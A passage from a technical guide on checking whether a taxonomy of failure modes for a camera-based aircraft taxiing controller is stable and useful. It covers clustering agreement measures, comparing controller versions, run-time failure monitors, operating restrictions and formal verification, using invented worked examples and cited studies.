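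To measure that error, the engineer can recreate 50 of the night failures in a flight simulator with the same starting states and time of day. If 40 of them fail there too, the name describes a weakness of the controller. If only 5 do, the engineer should inspect the generator's night images before repairing the controller.

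## Measuring whether the taxonomy is stable

The tests so far check one name at a time. A name can pass all of them even if a second run of the whole procedure would produce a different list, with two modes merged, one split or one missing. If the engineer plans to rank the modes and decide which to repair first, they need to know how much of the list a second run would reproduce.

### What to vary and how often

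The engineer changes one thing at a time, so that any difference in the list has a known cause. The table gives a protocol for the invented aircraft. The checks that take the least work come first, because retraining a generator to test the list is pointless if the list already changes with the clustering seed.

| What changes | Repeats | Cost of each repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering seed, including the seed of any dimension reduction | 20 | Seconds |
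| Clustering settings | 25 (five minimum cluster sizes × five values of minimum samples) | Seconds |
| Sample of failures | 100 random subsamples of 80% | Seconds |
| Prompt | 5 rephrasings | Up to 400 model calls |
| Embedding model or VLM version | 3 | New embeddings or explanations for 400 failures |
| Search run | 5 | 10,000 rollouts |
| Generator's training run | 3 | Training, then 10,000 rollouts |
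| Controller's training run or version | 3 | Training, then 10,000 rollouts |

The number of repeats limits what each check can show. If a mode recurs in 80 of 100 runs, the engineer knows its recurrence rate to within about 8 percentage points, but if it recurs in 16 of 20, the margin is about 18 points. Three retrained generators can reveal only a strong dependence on the training run, since a mode that appears half the time has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move around theme parks, used 300 random restarts and 1,000 subsamples. With only 400 failures, an engineer can run as many.

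Retraining the same controller on the same data with a new seed also changes which rollouts fail, so the engineer should measure that variation as a baseline before comparing two versions.

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), an overview of the theory, explains that subsamples that are too small destroy the groups, while subsamples that contain nearly everything give the same answer every time, whatever the data. Small modes are lost first. A mode with 17 failures keeps 13 or 14 of them in a typical 80% subsample, so HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15 would drop it in about 70% of runs. Lowering the minimum to 12 for the subsamples largely corrects this.

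Clustering the same failures with a new seed gives a second grouping that is easy to compare with the first. A new search returns different failures, so each grouping has to be extended to the other set before the two can be compared. Von Luxburg describes doing this by assigning each failure to the nearest cluster centre or by training a classifier on the existing clusters, though she cautions that nobody knows what bias the classifier introduces. After retraining the generator, the engineer has to extend the groupings using images rather than latent codes, because the same code now makes a different scene.

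### Two measures of agreement

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) scores the agreement between two groupings. It counts the pairs of failures that both runs put together and corrects for the number expected by chance. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of failures in cluster i of the first run and cluster j of the second, aᵢ and bⱼ the sizes of those clusters, n the total, and pairs(m) = m(m − 1)/2. Then

S = Σᵢⱼ pairs(nᵢⱼ), R₁ = Σᵢ pairs(aᵢ), R₂ = Σⱼ pairs(bⱼ), E = R₁ R₂ / pairs(n)

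ARI = (S − E) / ( (R₁ + R₂)/2 − E )

Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that agree no more than chance score about 0.

The cluster-wise Jaccard overlap scores one mode at a time. For a mode G and a cluster H from the second run,

J(G, H) = |G ∩ H| / |G ∪ H|

and the engineer keeps the highest value over all the clusters H.

In the invented example, 380 of the 400 failures have a group. Suppose that a second run finds only two clusters.

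| Mode (invented) | In cluster 1 | In cluster 2 | Total | Best overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, dark scenes | 190 | 10 | 200 | 190/210 = 0.90 |
| B, painted markings | 5 | 115 | 120 | 115/185 = 0.62 |
| C, hidden centreline | 5 | 55 | 60 | 55/185 = 0.30 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 380 | |

Here S = 26,060, R₁ = 28,810, R₂ = 36,010 and E ≈ 14,407, so the index is 11,653 / 18,003 ≈ 0.65. This moderate score reflects uneven agreement, since A came back almost intact but C was absorbed into B.

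Suppose another run finds three clusters, moves 24 of A's failures to B and 20 of B's to A, and leaves C unchanged. The index is again 0.65, but the overlaps are 0.80, 0.69 and 1.00. An engineer who saw only the index couldn't tell the run that lost the hidden-centreline cluster from this one, which reproduced it perfectly.

Both measures ignore failures without a group. If a second run left 150 failures unassigned, the scores on the other 250 could look excellent, so the engineer should also report the share of failures that have a group in both runs.

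Whether two names describe the same failure mode depends on the failures they cover, not on their wording. One prompt might produce the name "marking" and another "marking beside a worn centreline". In the invented tag counts, the first name fits 120 failures and the second fits 108 of the same 120, an overlap of 0.90, so both names describe the same mode.

### How much clusterings vary in practice

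Many pipelines reduce the embeddings with UMAP before clustering them. UMAP places similar items close together and pushes apart randomly chosen pairs, moving each point immediately, so the order of the random draws affects the final layout. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, measured how this affects the clusters. They ran UMAP and then HDBSCAN five times on protein measurements from 56,962 cells, with the same input and settings but no fixed seed. The number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45. The median ARI between runs was 0.611, and after they matched the clusters one to one, 20.8% of the cells had changed assignment.

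The layouts were similar across runs, with a median correlation of 0.937 between their distances. Chen and colleagues also built a replacement for UMAP's optimiser whose layouts agreed almost perfectly (0.999), but 22% of the assignments still changed. Similar plots are therefore poor evidence that the taxonomy is the same. This was one dataset, and nobody checked which clusters were biologically right.

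Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used a similar pipeline on 618 errors in clinical notes that AI medical scribes wrote from consultations. They embedded a description of each error and clustered the descriptions. Three UMAP seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with ARIs of 0.667, 0.707 and 0.808 between pairs of runs (mean 0.727). Changing the settings gave between 17 and 54 clusters, a much wider range than changing the seed did.

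Their clusters also show why varying the seed isn't enough. Two clusters, of 18 and 11 errors, each came entirely from a single consultation. Such a cluster could appear under every seed but disappear with a new set of consultations. A genetic search can cause the same problem in the runway failures by producing dozens of variants of one code, so the engineer should leave out whole families of related codes when drawing subsamples.

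Fox and colleagues found a much larger effect in the step that decided what counted as an error. The same model, given the same evidence, confirmed 9.3% of 1,295 sampled candidates with a strict review prompt and 79.0% with a lenient one. A simulator avoids most of this sensitivity because it applies a fixed rule to decide whether the aircraft left the runway. But a VLM that decides whether each scene fits the name "worn centreline" could be just as sensitive to its prompt.

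Huang and colleagues varied HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 3 to 15 and its minimum samples from 1 to 9 in *ProbeLLM*, their method of finding language-model failures. For each pair of failures, they computed the share of settings that put both in the same cluster, then averaged over the pairs that shared a cluster under at least one setting. The average ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four language models they tested.

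Huang and colleagues conclude that the failure modes are not sensitive to the settings. That seems too strong for the lowest scores, where two failures grouped together under at least one setting are grouped together under only about half of them. Large clusters also raise the score, and a method that put every failure in one cluster would score 1. The score measures only the effect of the settings. When they changed the model that writes the test questions, which plays the role of the search, the number of clusters rose from 6 to 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but stayed at 10 for GPT-5.2.

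Finer taxonomies tend to be less stable. *AICCA* (2022), an atlas of cloud types, compared 30 clusterings of different subsets of satellite images. The mean ARI fell from 0.48 with 8 clusters to 0.32 with 48. An engineer who starts with many small groups and merges them, as recommended earlier, should measure stability after merging.

None of these measurements concerns controllers. The closest work is a study of driving failures by Humeniuk and colleagues, who describe Leiden's clusters as typically stable and criticise HDBSCAN as sensitive to its settings. They tuned their clustering to match scenarios sorted by hand, which doesn't show that a new set of collisions would give the same groups. The figures from cells, clinical notes and clouds suggest an ARI of 0.6 to 0.7 would be unremarkable for runway failures, but they aren't enough to predict the actual value.

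### Remedies and what they cost

**Consensus over runs.** The engineer clusters many subsamples and computes, for each pair of failures,

Mᵢⱼ = (runs that put i and j together) / (runs that include both)

With 1,000 subsamples of 80%, a given pair of failures appears together in about 640. M is the share of those runs that put the pair in the same cluster, so if 576 do, M is 0.90. Clustering the failures again with 1 − M as the distance gives a consensus grouping. Gupta and colleagues use a similar idea to reconcile taxonomies from rephrased prompts. For 400 failures, the computation takes minutes, but the consensus accounts only for the choices the engineer varied. If every run uses an embedding that barely captures worn paint, the consensus taxonomy will not include it.

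With a fixed seed, Chen and colleagues got identical clusters in all five runs. UMAP then had to run on one processor core, which raised its time from 15 to 49 seconds, a trivial delay for a few hundred failures. The repeated result is no more correct than those from other seeds, because the seed only selects one of the possible taxonomies. The same seed may also give a different result with a different processor or software library. Fixing the seed is still useful when an engineer changes a setting and wants to know that the setting caused the difference.

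To build a taxonomy of geographic web searches, Ilyankou, Cavazzi and Haworth (2026) tried 108 combinations of settings with one seed, reran the ten best with six seeds, and chose one whose scores were good and varied little across seeds. They measured cluster quality, the number of clusters and the share of unassigned searches. All three can stay the same while searches move between clusters, so an engineer who copies this design should also measure the Jaccard overlaps.

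**Reporting modes that recur.** A reasonable rule is to call a mode established if its best overlap exceeds 0.5 in at least 80% of runs. The 0.5 threshold makes each match unique. If J(G, H) > 0.5, more than half of G's failures lie in H and more than half of H's lie in G, so G can't match another cluster that well, and no other mode can match H that well.

Deleting modes that recur in too few runs can remove rare ones. Suppose mode C recurs in only 55% of runs because it has just 60 failures. Deleting it would remove from the taxonomy a condition in which 40% of rollouts fail. The engineer should mark it "provisional" instead and run new rollouts near its latent codes.

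An "unassigned" class avoids forcing every failure into a group, which would blur the groups and make the list look more complete than it is. But the class can become very large. In *ProbeLLM*, it held 32% to 51% of the failures, compared with 9% for the scribes' errors. The engineer should give each mode's frequency as a share of all failures, because a mode with 30% of the assigned failures may have only 15% of the total.

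### Stable but wrong, unstable but useful

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed why choosing the number of clusters that gives the most stable result can fail. It studied algorithms that minimise an objective function, such as k-means, on very large samples. If one grouping has the lowest value, the algorithm finds it every time, so the result is stable whether or not the grouping means anything. The algorithm switches between groupings when symmetry in the data makes several tie for the lowest value.

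For example, suppose that half the points are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 4 and the other half over the interval from 12 to 16. There are clearly two groups, but the engineer sets k-means to find three. It has to split one interval, and splitting either one gives the same total squared distance, so the result is unstable. If the right interval holds slightly more than half of the points, splitting it gives a smaller total. K-means then splits it every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong.

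Points spread evenly over an interval have no groups, but k-means cuts them into equal parts and is stable for any number of parts. K-means could be just as stable on the runway failures if it split them by distance along the runway, which in the earlier example was unrelated to how often the aircraft failed.

To check whether stability reflects real modes, the engineer can shuffle each coordinate of the embeddings separately among the failures, which destroys any groups that depend on several coordinates, and repeat the protocol. If the clusters are about as stable on the shuffled data as on the real data, their stability is not evidence of real modes. Von Luxburg describes this correction but notes that in her experience it often makes no difference, and that nobody had properly compared the alternatives.

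*How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) partly defends using stability to choose the number of clusters. The 2006 theory assumes that the algorithm finds the best grouping, but real k-means can get stuck in a worse one, depending on its starting centres. If the groups are well separated and the starting centres are suitable, the most stable number of clusters is often the true one. Which result applies therefore depends on whether the failures form separate groups, and scenes that range from dusk to full night do not.

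Instability is more informative to the engineer than stability. According to Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008), instability can't exceed a limit set by the amount of data near the boundaries between clusters. High instability therefore means that a boundary runs through a crowded region, though such a boundary can also be stable.

Such a boundary may still be useful. An engineer who wants to ban taxiing below some light level has to draw a line somewhere between dusk and night, even if every clustering run puts it in a different place. A failure mode can also be real when its cluster is unstable. For example, an engineer can test on new rollouts whether the aircraft fails 40% of the time when a vehicle hides the centreline for eight steps, and that test doesn't depend on any clustering.

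Two runs may also disagree because both groupings are valid. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues that true clusters have no single definition, because people group things for different purposes. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) gives the example of sorting crabs by species or by sex. Failures on a runway can likewise form groups by condition or by mechanism.

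An average score hides this situation. Suppose 12 of 20 runs agree with one another at an index of 0.95, the other 8 also agree at 0.95, and the index between the two sets is 0.30. The mean over all pairs is 0.62, close to the figure for the cells, but here it comes from two highly repeatable taxonomies. The engineer should look at the full table of pairwise scores before averaging, and can report both taxonomies if each is useful.

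### Matching modes between controller versions

When an engineer retrains the controller and repeats the procedure, the new list will have new names, so the two lists can't be reliably compared by name. Comparing the number of modes is also unreliable, because HDBSCAN finds fewer clusters when it has fewer failures. Huang and colleagues found 16 clusters of failures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5 for GPT-5.2, and they interpret the drop as newer models eliminating whole categories of failure. But the error rate also fell from 75% to 29% with the same number of tests per benchmark, so some of the drop may come from having fewer failures to cluster. If the old controller failed 400 times and the new one 250, the engineer should cluster random samples of 250 old failures before comparing the counts.

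To match the modes themselves, the engineer can follow these steps:

1. Keep the old generator, and rerun the same 10,000 codes and starting states with the new controller.
2. Assign each new failure to one of the old modes or to "none", using the old descriptions or a classifier trained on the old clusters.
3. Cluster the new failures without using the old list.
4. Count how many failures each old mode shares with each new cluster.

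Suppose that the new controller fails in 250 rollouts.

| Old mode assigned to the new failure (invented) | New cluster "vehicle ahead" | New cluster "stripe along runway" | New cluster "wet surface at dusk" | Unassigned | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, dark scenes | 0 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |
| B, painted markings | 1 | 110 | 2 | 5 | 118 |
| C, hidden centreline | 55 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 57 |
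| None | 2 | 3 | 35 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 58 | 115 | 40 | 37 | 250 |

Three mode names disappeared and three new ones appeared, but only "wet surface at dusk" is a new mode, since 35 of its 40 failures fit no old mode. "Vehicle ahead" has an overlap of 55/60 = 0.92 with C, and "stripe along runway" has an overlap of 110/123 = 0.89 with B, so the retraining did nothing to fix either mode.

Mode A has no matching cluster, but that could mean only that too few failures remain to form one. Comparing failure rates settles the question. Of the 1,000 dark rollouts, 200 failed before and 30 fail now. The new rate is 3%, and its 95% interval of about 1.9% to 4.1% includes the new controller's overall rate of 2.5%, so darkness no longer stands out as a cause of failure. If the engineer trained the new controller on those same codes, fresh dark scenes would give a fairer test.

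Rerunning old codes can't find conditions that the old search missed, so the engineer also needs a new search aimed at the new controller. If a mode doesn't appear in that search, that alone is weak evidence that it is gone, because the search may have turned up other failures that were easier to find.

The engineer should also read the whole row for each mode, because the best overlap can be low even when no failures are missing. If the 118 failures of B had split into clusters of 60 and 58, for example, the best overlap would be only 0.51.

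## Using the taxonomy to improve or restrict the controller

An accurate, stable list of failure modes is worth making only if it changes what the engineer does next. It can guide which data to collect, when to override the controller, where to forbid its use, and what to try to prove about it.

### When an entry is actionable

An entry in the taxonomy is actionable if it passes five tests, each of which supports a different decision.

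| Test | How the engineer checks it | Decision it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognisable at run time | A sensor or classifier detects the condition before the aircraft leaves the runway | When to slow down or hand over |
| Reproducible on demand | New rollouts with the condition fail at about the recorded rate | What data to collect |
| Assignable to a component | Replacing one component's output with the correct value removes the failure | Which part to repair |
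| Rankable | Frequency and severity are both known | What to repair first |
| Removable | After the repair, fresh rollouts with the condition fail no more often than others | When to close the entry |

Severity can change the ranking. On the invented runway, dark scenes cause 200 failures and hidden centrelines cause 60. But suppose 20 of the 60 end in a collision with the vehicle, and a collision is ten times as severe as rolling onto the grass. The hidden centrelines then have a severity score of 40 + 200 = 240, compared with 200 for the dark scenes.

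Engineers can easily blame the wrong component for a failure. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, compared the images on which a taxiing controller's vision network made large errors with the states from which the aircraft left the runway. The two sets overlapped poorly at every error threshold tested. The aircraft recovered from some large errors, while some small ones grew until it left the runway. They also found states near the runway's edge that failed in every light and cloud condition, partly because the aircraft couldn't turn quickly enough. To check whether the vision network is responsible, the engineer can rerun the failure with the true position fed to the steering formula. If the aircraft still leaves the runway, training the network on more images won't prevent that failure.

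### Collecting data where the controller fails

Gupta and colleagues used their list of failure modes to improve the simulated office robot that steers by camera. They collected demonstrations in parts of the environment that matched the list, such as those with featureless walls or thin objects. Fine-tuning on 40,000 of these samples cut the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number of samples collected uniformly cut it only to 34%.

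The guided data therefore cut the failure rate by 28 percentage points, and the uniform data cut it by 12. This is good evidence for collecting data where the robot fails, but weaker evidence for the taxonomy, because the coordinates of past collisions might have led to the same places. Isolating the taxonomy's effect would require a third robot, fine-tuned on 40,000 samples collected near failures that nobody had grouped or named. Each method also has only one result, so the effect of the training seed is unknown.

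Slack and colleagues included a similar control for image classifiers. Fine-tuning on grouped failures beat fine-tuning on ungrouped ones, although the test images came from the same groups. The nearest evidence for a closed loop comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who retrained the taxiing controller on failures without naming them. They took images from unsafe states on one runway, labelled them with the aircraft's true position, and added them to the original training data. After retraining, the set of unsafe starting states was 20% smaller. This figure can't be compared directly with the office robot's result, which is a share of sampled runs.

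After retraining, the network's position error fell by 10% on a second runway that had supplied none of the new images, but the original controller did better from some starting states. The team had to repeat the failure images to give them enough weight, while keeping enough ordinary images to stop the network from losing what it had already learned. Reporting a failure rate for each named mode, instead of a single total, would show in which conditions the controller had become worse.

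Names should help most in places the robot hasn't visited. A list of collision coordinates doesn't apply to a new building, but an engineer can look for "thin protruding objects" there. A fair test would use each of the three ways of collecting data in one building and then compare the resulting failure rates in another.

### Warning before a failure

Gupta and colleagues also used the taxonomy in a run-time monitor, which raises an alarm when it predicts that the controller will fail. The monitor prompts a VLM with the recent observations to judge whether a safety violation is likely. They tested it with and without the list of failure modes in the prompt, on 200 familiar and 200 unfamiliar driving videos, and on 326 robot runs in a familiar building and 300 in an unfamiliar one. The table gives F1 scores.

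| Monitor | Driving: familiar / unfamiliar | Driving: warning time | Robot: familiar / unfamiliar | Robot: warning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLM with the failure list | 71.4% / 77.9% | 0.61 s | 77.2% / 50.0% | 1.21 s |
| Same VLM without the list | 54.1% / 69.6% | 0.47 s | 67.4% / 40.5% | 0.76 s |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples | 65.3% / 25.2% | 0.51 s | 78.8% / 22.4% | 1.01 s |
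| Language model with examples of normal and anomalous scenes | 12.3% / 49.7% | 0.17 s | 40.0% / 27.2% | 1.38 s |

In both settings, the list raised the monitor's F1 score by 8 to 17 points and led to earlier warnings. The trained classifiers matched the monitor or came close on familiar data but did badly on unfamiliar data. Even with the list, the monitor's F1 score was only 50% in the unfamiliar building, which is what it would score if it missed half the failures and half its alarms were false.

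A control is missing here too. The driving failure modes resembled a US government crash typology, so a monitor prompted with that public list might have done as well without any failure analysis. The short warning times also limit what the monitor can do. At 5 m/s, the taxiing aircraft covers 6 metres in 1.21 seconds, and the VLM's response uses up part of that time.

In one demonstration, the robot's controller misclassified a glass door as open space. The monitor detected a similarity to a known failure mode and switched to a planner that uses the room's geometry, which prevented a collision.

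A monitor can be built without naming the failures. Chakraborty and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise camera images from which the taxiing aircraft would later leave the runway. They labelled the images automatically by computing which states on each runway lead to a failure within ten seconds, at different times of day and under clear and overcast skies. The classifier trained on 240,000 images from three runways, in the morning and at night. It flagged some images in which the controller mistakes runway markings for the centreline, a cause of failure that people had previously found by inspecting trajectories. It also classified one view as dangerous by day but safe at night, when lights along the centreline help the controller.

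They then used held-out failure images to set the alarm threshold so that the detector should catch at least 99.5% of failures on similar data. The resulting threshold was a predicted failure probability of about 2%, rather than the usual 50%. In evening tests on five runways, the share of failures caught rose from 98.0% to 99.2%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. At San Francisco, one of two runways absent from the training data, accuracy fell to about 71% because of false alarms. The detector also missed failures caused by yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

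The aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s with each alarm until the detector classified the view as safe again. This cut the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction and about twice the effect of retraining. At the reported 25 images per second, stopping from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds of continuous alarms, so a stronger response might prevent more failures.

### Choosing a response by predicted mode

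The monitor responds to every predicted failure by slowing down. If it also predicted the failure mode, it could choose a specific response, such as switching to satellite positioning in the dark or stopping when a vehicle hides the centreline.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a monitor can predict the failure mode of a vision-language-action model, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction. A small network, VLA-TuG, reads the controller's internal activations and produces a failure score and a guess at the mode, chosen from ten fixed in advance, such as "grasp failure", "wrong object" and "no progress". Gemini labelled the training runs from video, at about one cent per failure.

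The table shows how often the prediction was right at the first alarm, averaged over the modes so that common ones don't dominate. Podolinsky and colleagues merged rare modes for scoring, which left seven in simulation and five on the real robot.

| Unseen tasks | Top guess correct | By chance | Correct mode among top three | By chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, new tasks | 25.5% | 14.3% | 59.9% | 42.9% |
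| Simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 22.6% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| Simulation, new skills | 20.3% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| Real robot | 21.7% | 20.0% | 70.4% | 60.0% |

On familiar tasks, the top guess was right 34% to 36% of the time in simulation and 54% of the time on the real robot, excluding failures that raised no alarm. The paper's headline gain of up to 44% in top-three accuracy is the relative increase from 39.0%, the score from always naming the three most common failure modes, to 56.3%. Random guessing scores 42.9%, so the relative gain over chance is 31%.

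Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three most likely modes. That is sensible with ten modes but pointless on the invented runway, which has only three, so none would be ruled out. Acting on the single most likely mode would usually mean choosing the wrong response on an unseen task. They corrected a few runs, for example by pausing the controller and moving the gripper towards a mushroom it was about to miss, but they present these as demonstrations and did not measure how often such corrections work. Training the network to predict modes did not consistently improve failure detection.

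Another of their results does carry over to the runway. They choose an alarm threshold that limits the false-alarm rate to α and catches at least a share β of failures before they happen. If a share π of runs fail, the probability that an alarm is correct is at least

πβ / ( πβ + (1 − π)α )

With α = 20% and β = 35%, their lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct was about 71%, in simulations where more than half of the runs failed. On a runway where 4% of rollouts fail, the same α and β guarantee only 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.192) ≈ 7%. The response to an alarm on the runway must therefore cause little enough disruption that many false alarms are tolerable.

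For now, the controller is safer if it slows down at any alarm and uses a specific response only where a separate source can confirm the condition. A light sensor can confirm darkness, and an airport map can show where there are markings beside the centreline.

### Forbidding the dangerous conditions

If a repair isn't ready, the engineer can restrict where and when the controller operates. A named attribute makes the restriction easy to write down. For example, "night" becomes "no taxiing by camera after dusk", which a clock can enforce. In the fresh rollouts that confirmed the performance gap for "night", this rule would have removed 175 of the 400 failures and 12.5% of the operating time.

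Some narrower rules give up much less for each failure they remove. In the table, the figures for the night rule come from the fresh rollouts, and those for the other rules come from the original 10,000.

| Rule (invented) | Operating time lost | Failures removed | Failures removed per 1% of time | Remaining failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No taxiing at night | 12.5% | 175 | 14 | 2.6% |
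| No taxiing in dark scenes | 10% | 200 | 20 | 2.2% |
| No taxiing in dark scenes from more than 3 m off the centreline | 4% | 180 | 45 | 2.3% |
| No taxiing where a marking lies beside a worn centreline | 2.7% | 108 | 40 | 3.0% |

The third rule looks best, but the aircraft needs to know its distance from the centreline. The camera can't measure that reliably in the dark, which is why the rule exists, so the aircraft would need another source of position, which it could also use to steer. The fourth rule might be unnecessary, since the airport could repaint the centreline.

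The time lost depends on the operator's schedule, not the generator's prior. An airline that does a third of its taxiing at night would lose a third of its operating time under the night rule. The failures also disappear only if the camera's replacement is safer in those conditions.

A plausible rule can also be wrong. Chakraborty and Bansal's results from the real taxiing controller showed that darkness hid both the centreline and a misleading strip, so moving night traffic from that part of the runway to the morning would replace one failure with another. Chakraborty and colleagues found that overcast skies hardly changed the set of unsafe states, so a ban on cloudy days would have lost operating time for almost no benefit. The aircraft's evening shadow also had little effect on their controller, although shadows badly disturbed the Boeing system that Fremont and colleagues tested. An operating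 limit applies to one controller, so the engineer should check it again after each retraining.

### Narrowing a formal proof

Known failures also help the engineer choose which conditions a formal proof should cover. This choice is difficult if the generator's latent variables have no meaning.

Suppose a latent variable z shifts the controller's position estimate by 2z metres, and z lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The verifier must allow for an error from −1.6 to 1.6 metres. The steering formula multiplies this error by 0.74, so the steering angle can vary over a range of 2.4 degrees at every step. This enlarges the next set of possible positions, which requires a wider range of images, and so on. Excluding night scenes would help, but nobody knows which values of z produce them.

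Now suppose the variable is darkness d, which runs from 0 in full daylight to 1 at night and shifts the estimate by 3.2d metres. Without an operating limit, the steering range is the same as before. If the operating limit keeps d below 0.25, the error lies between 0 and 0.8 metres and the steering range shrinks to 0.6 degrees. The limit on darkness therefore restricts both when the aircraft may operate and which cases the proof must cover.

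Geng and colleagues measured how much such latent variables hinder verification on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum and braking behind a stopped vehicle. They compared a conditional GAN with two latent variables to their deterministic model, which has none. For each set of starting states, the verifier computes an upper and a lower bound on the margin by which a run meets its requirement. If zero lies between the bounds, they don't establish whether the system is safe.

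The GAN's bounds were 1.9 to 69 times as far apart, and the sets of states it allowed were 2 to 637 times as large. Both maximums came from balancing the pole. On the other three tasks, none of which was taxiing, the ratios were at most about 4 and 6. The GAN's sets stayed large even when the starting states covered only 1% of the usual range, which suggests that the latent variables were responsible. But the GAN was also trained differently and reproduced the real camera images less accurately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latent variables.

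A generator with physical variables, such as the one by Akinwande and colleagues, is better suited to proving that the controller is safe by day than a model with no latent variables. The engineer could also keep an ordinary latent code z and restrict it with an attribute direction n for darkness, requiring nᵀz to stay below some value. The proof would then cover all codes with a low darkness score, but the score only approximates how dark the scene is.

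### Failures without a good name

All of these uses favour failures that are easy to name. Darkness, for example, is easy for a VLM to name and for a data-collection team to find. Other failures have no visible condition to name. Chakraborty and colleagues' detector made most of its mistakes on states near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They show two almost identical images, only one of which comes from a state that leads off the runway. No description of the scene could separate these images, so a taxonomy based on appearance would probably leave such failures unassigned or put them in the wrong group.

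If the engineer spends the whole budget on named modes, the unassigned failures get no attention and look less important with each round of repairs. The engineer would be sensible to reserve part of the budget, perhaps a quarter, for unassigned failures and uniformly collected data. Uniformly collected data alone lowered the office robot's failure rate by 12 percentage points.

A repaired mode can also return under another name. In the invented retraining example, most dark scenes stopped failing, but a mode named "wet surface at dusk" appeared. Few of its 40 failures fit an old mode, so the engineer would naturally treat it as a new problem.

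But both names may describe a centreline too faint for the network to detect. To test this, the engineer can brighten the centreline in all 40 scenes and rerun them with the same wet surface and light. If 30 of the 40 now succeed, the retraining taught the controller to handle darkness but not faint lines. More images of wet runways might then remove the name from the list again without repairing the weakness, while images of faint lines in many conditions would address it directly.
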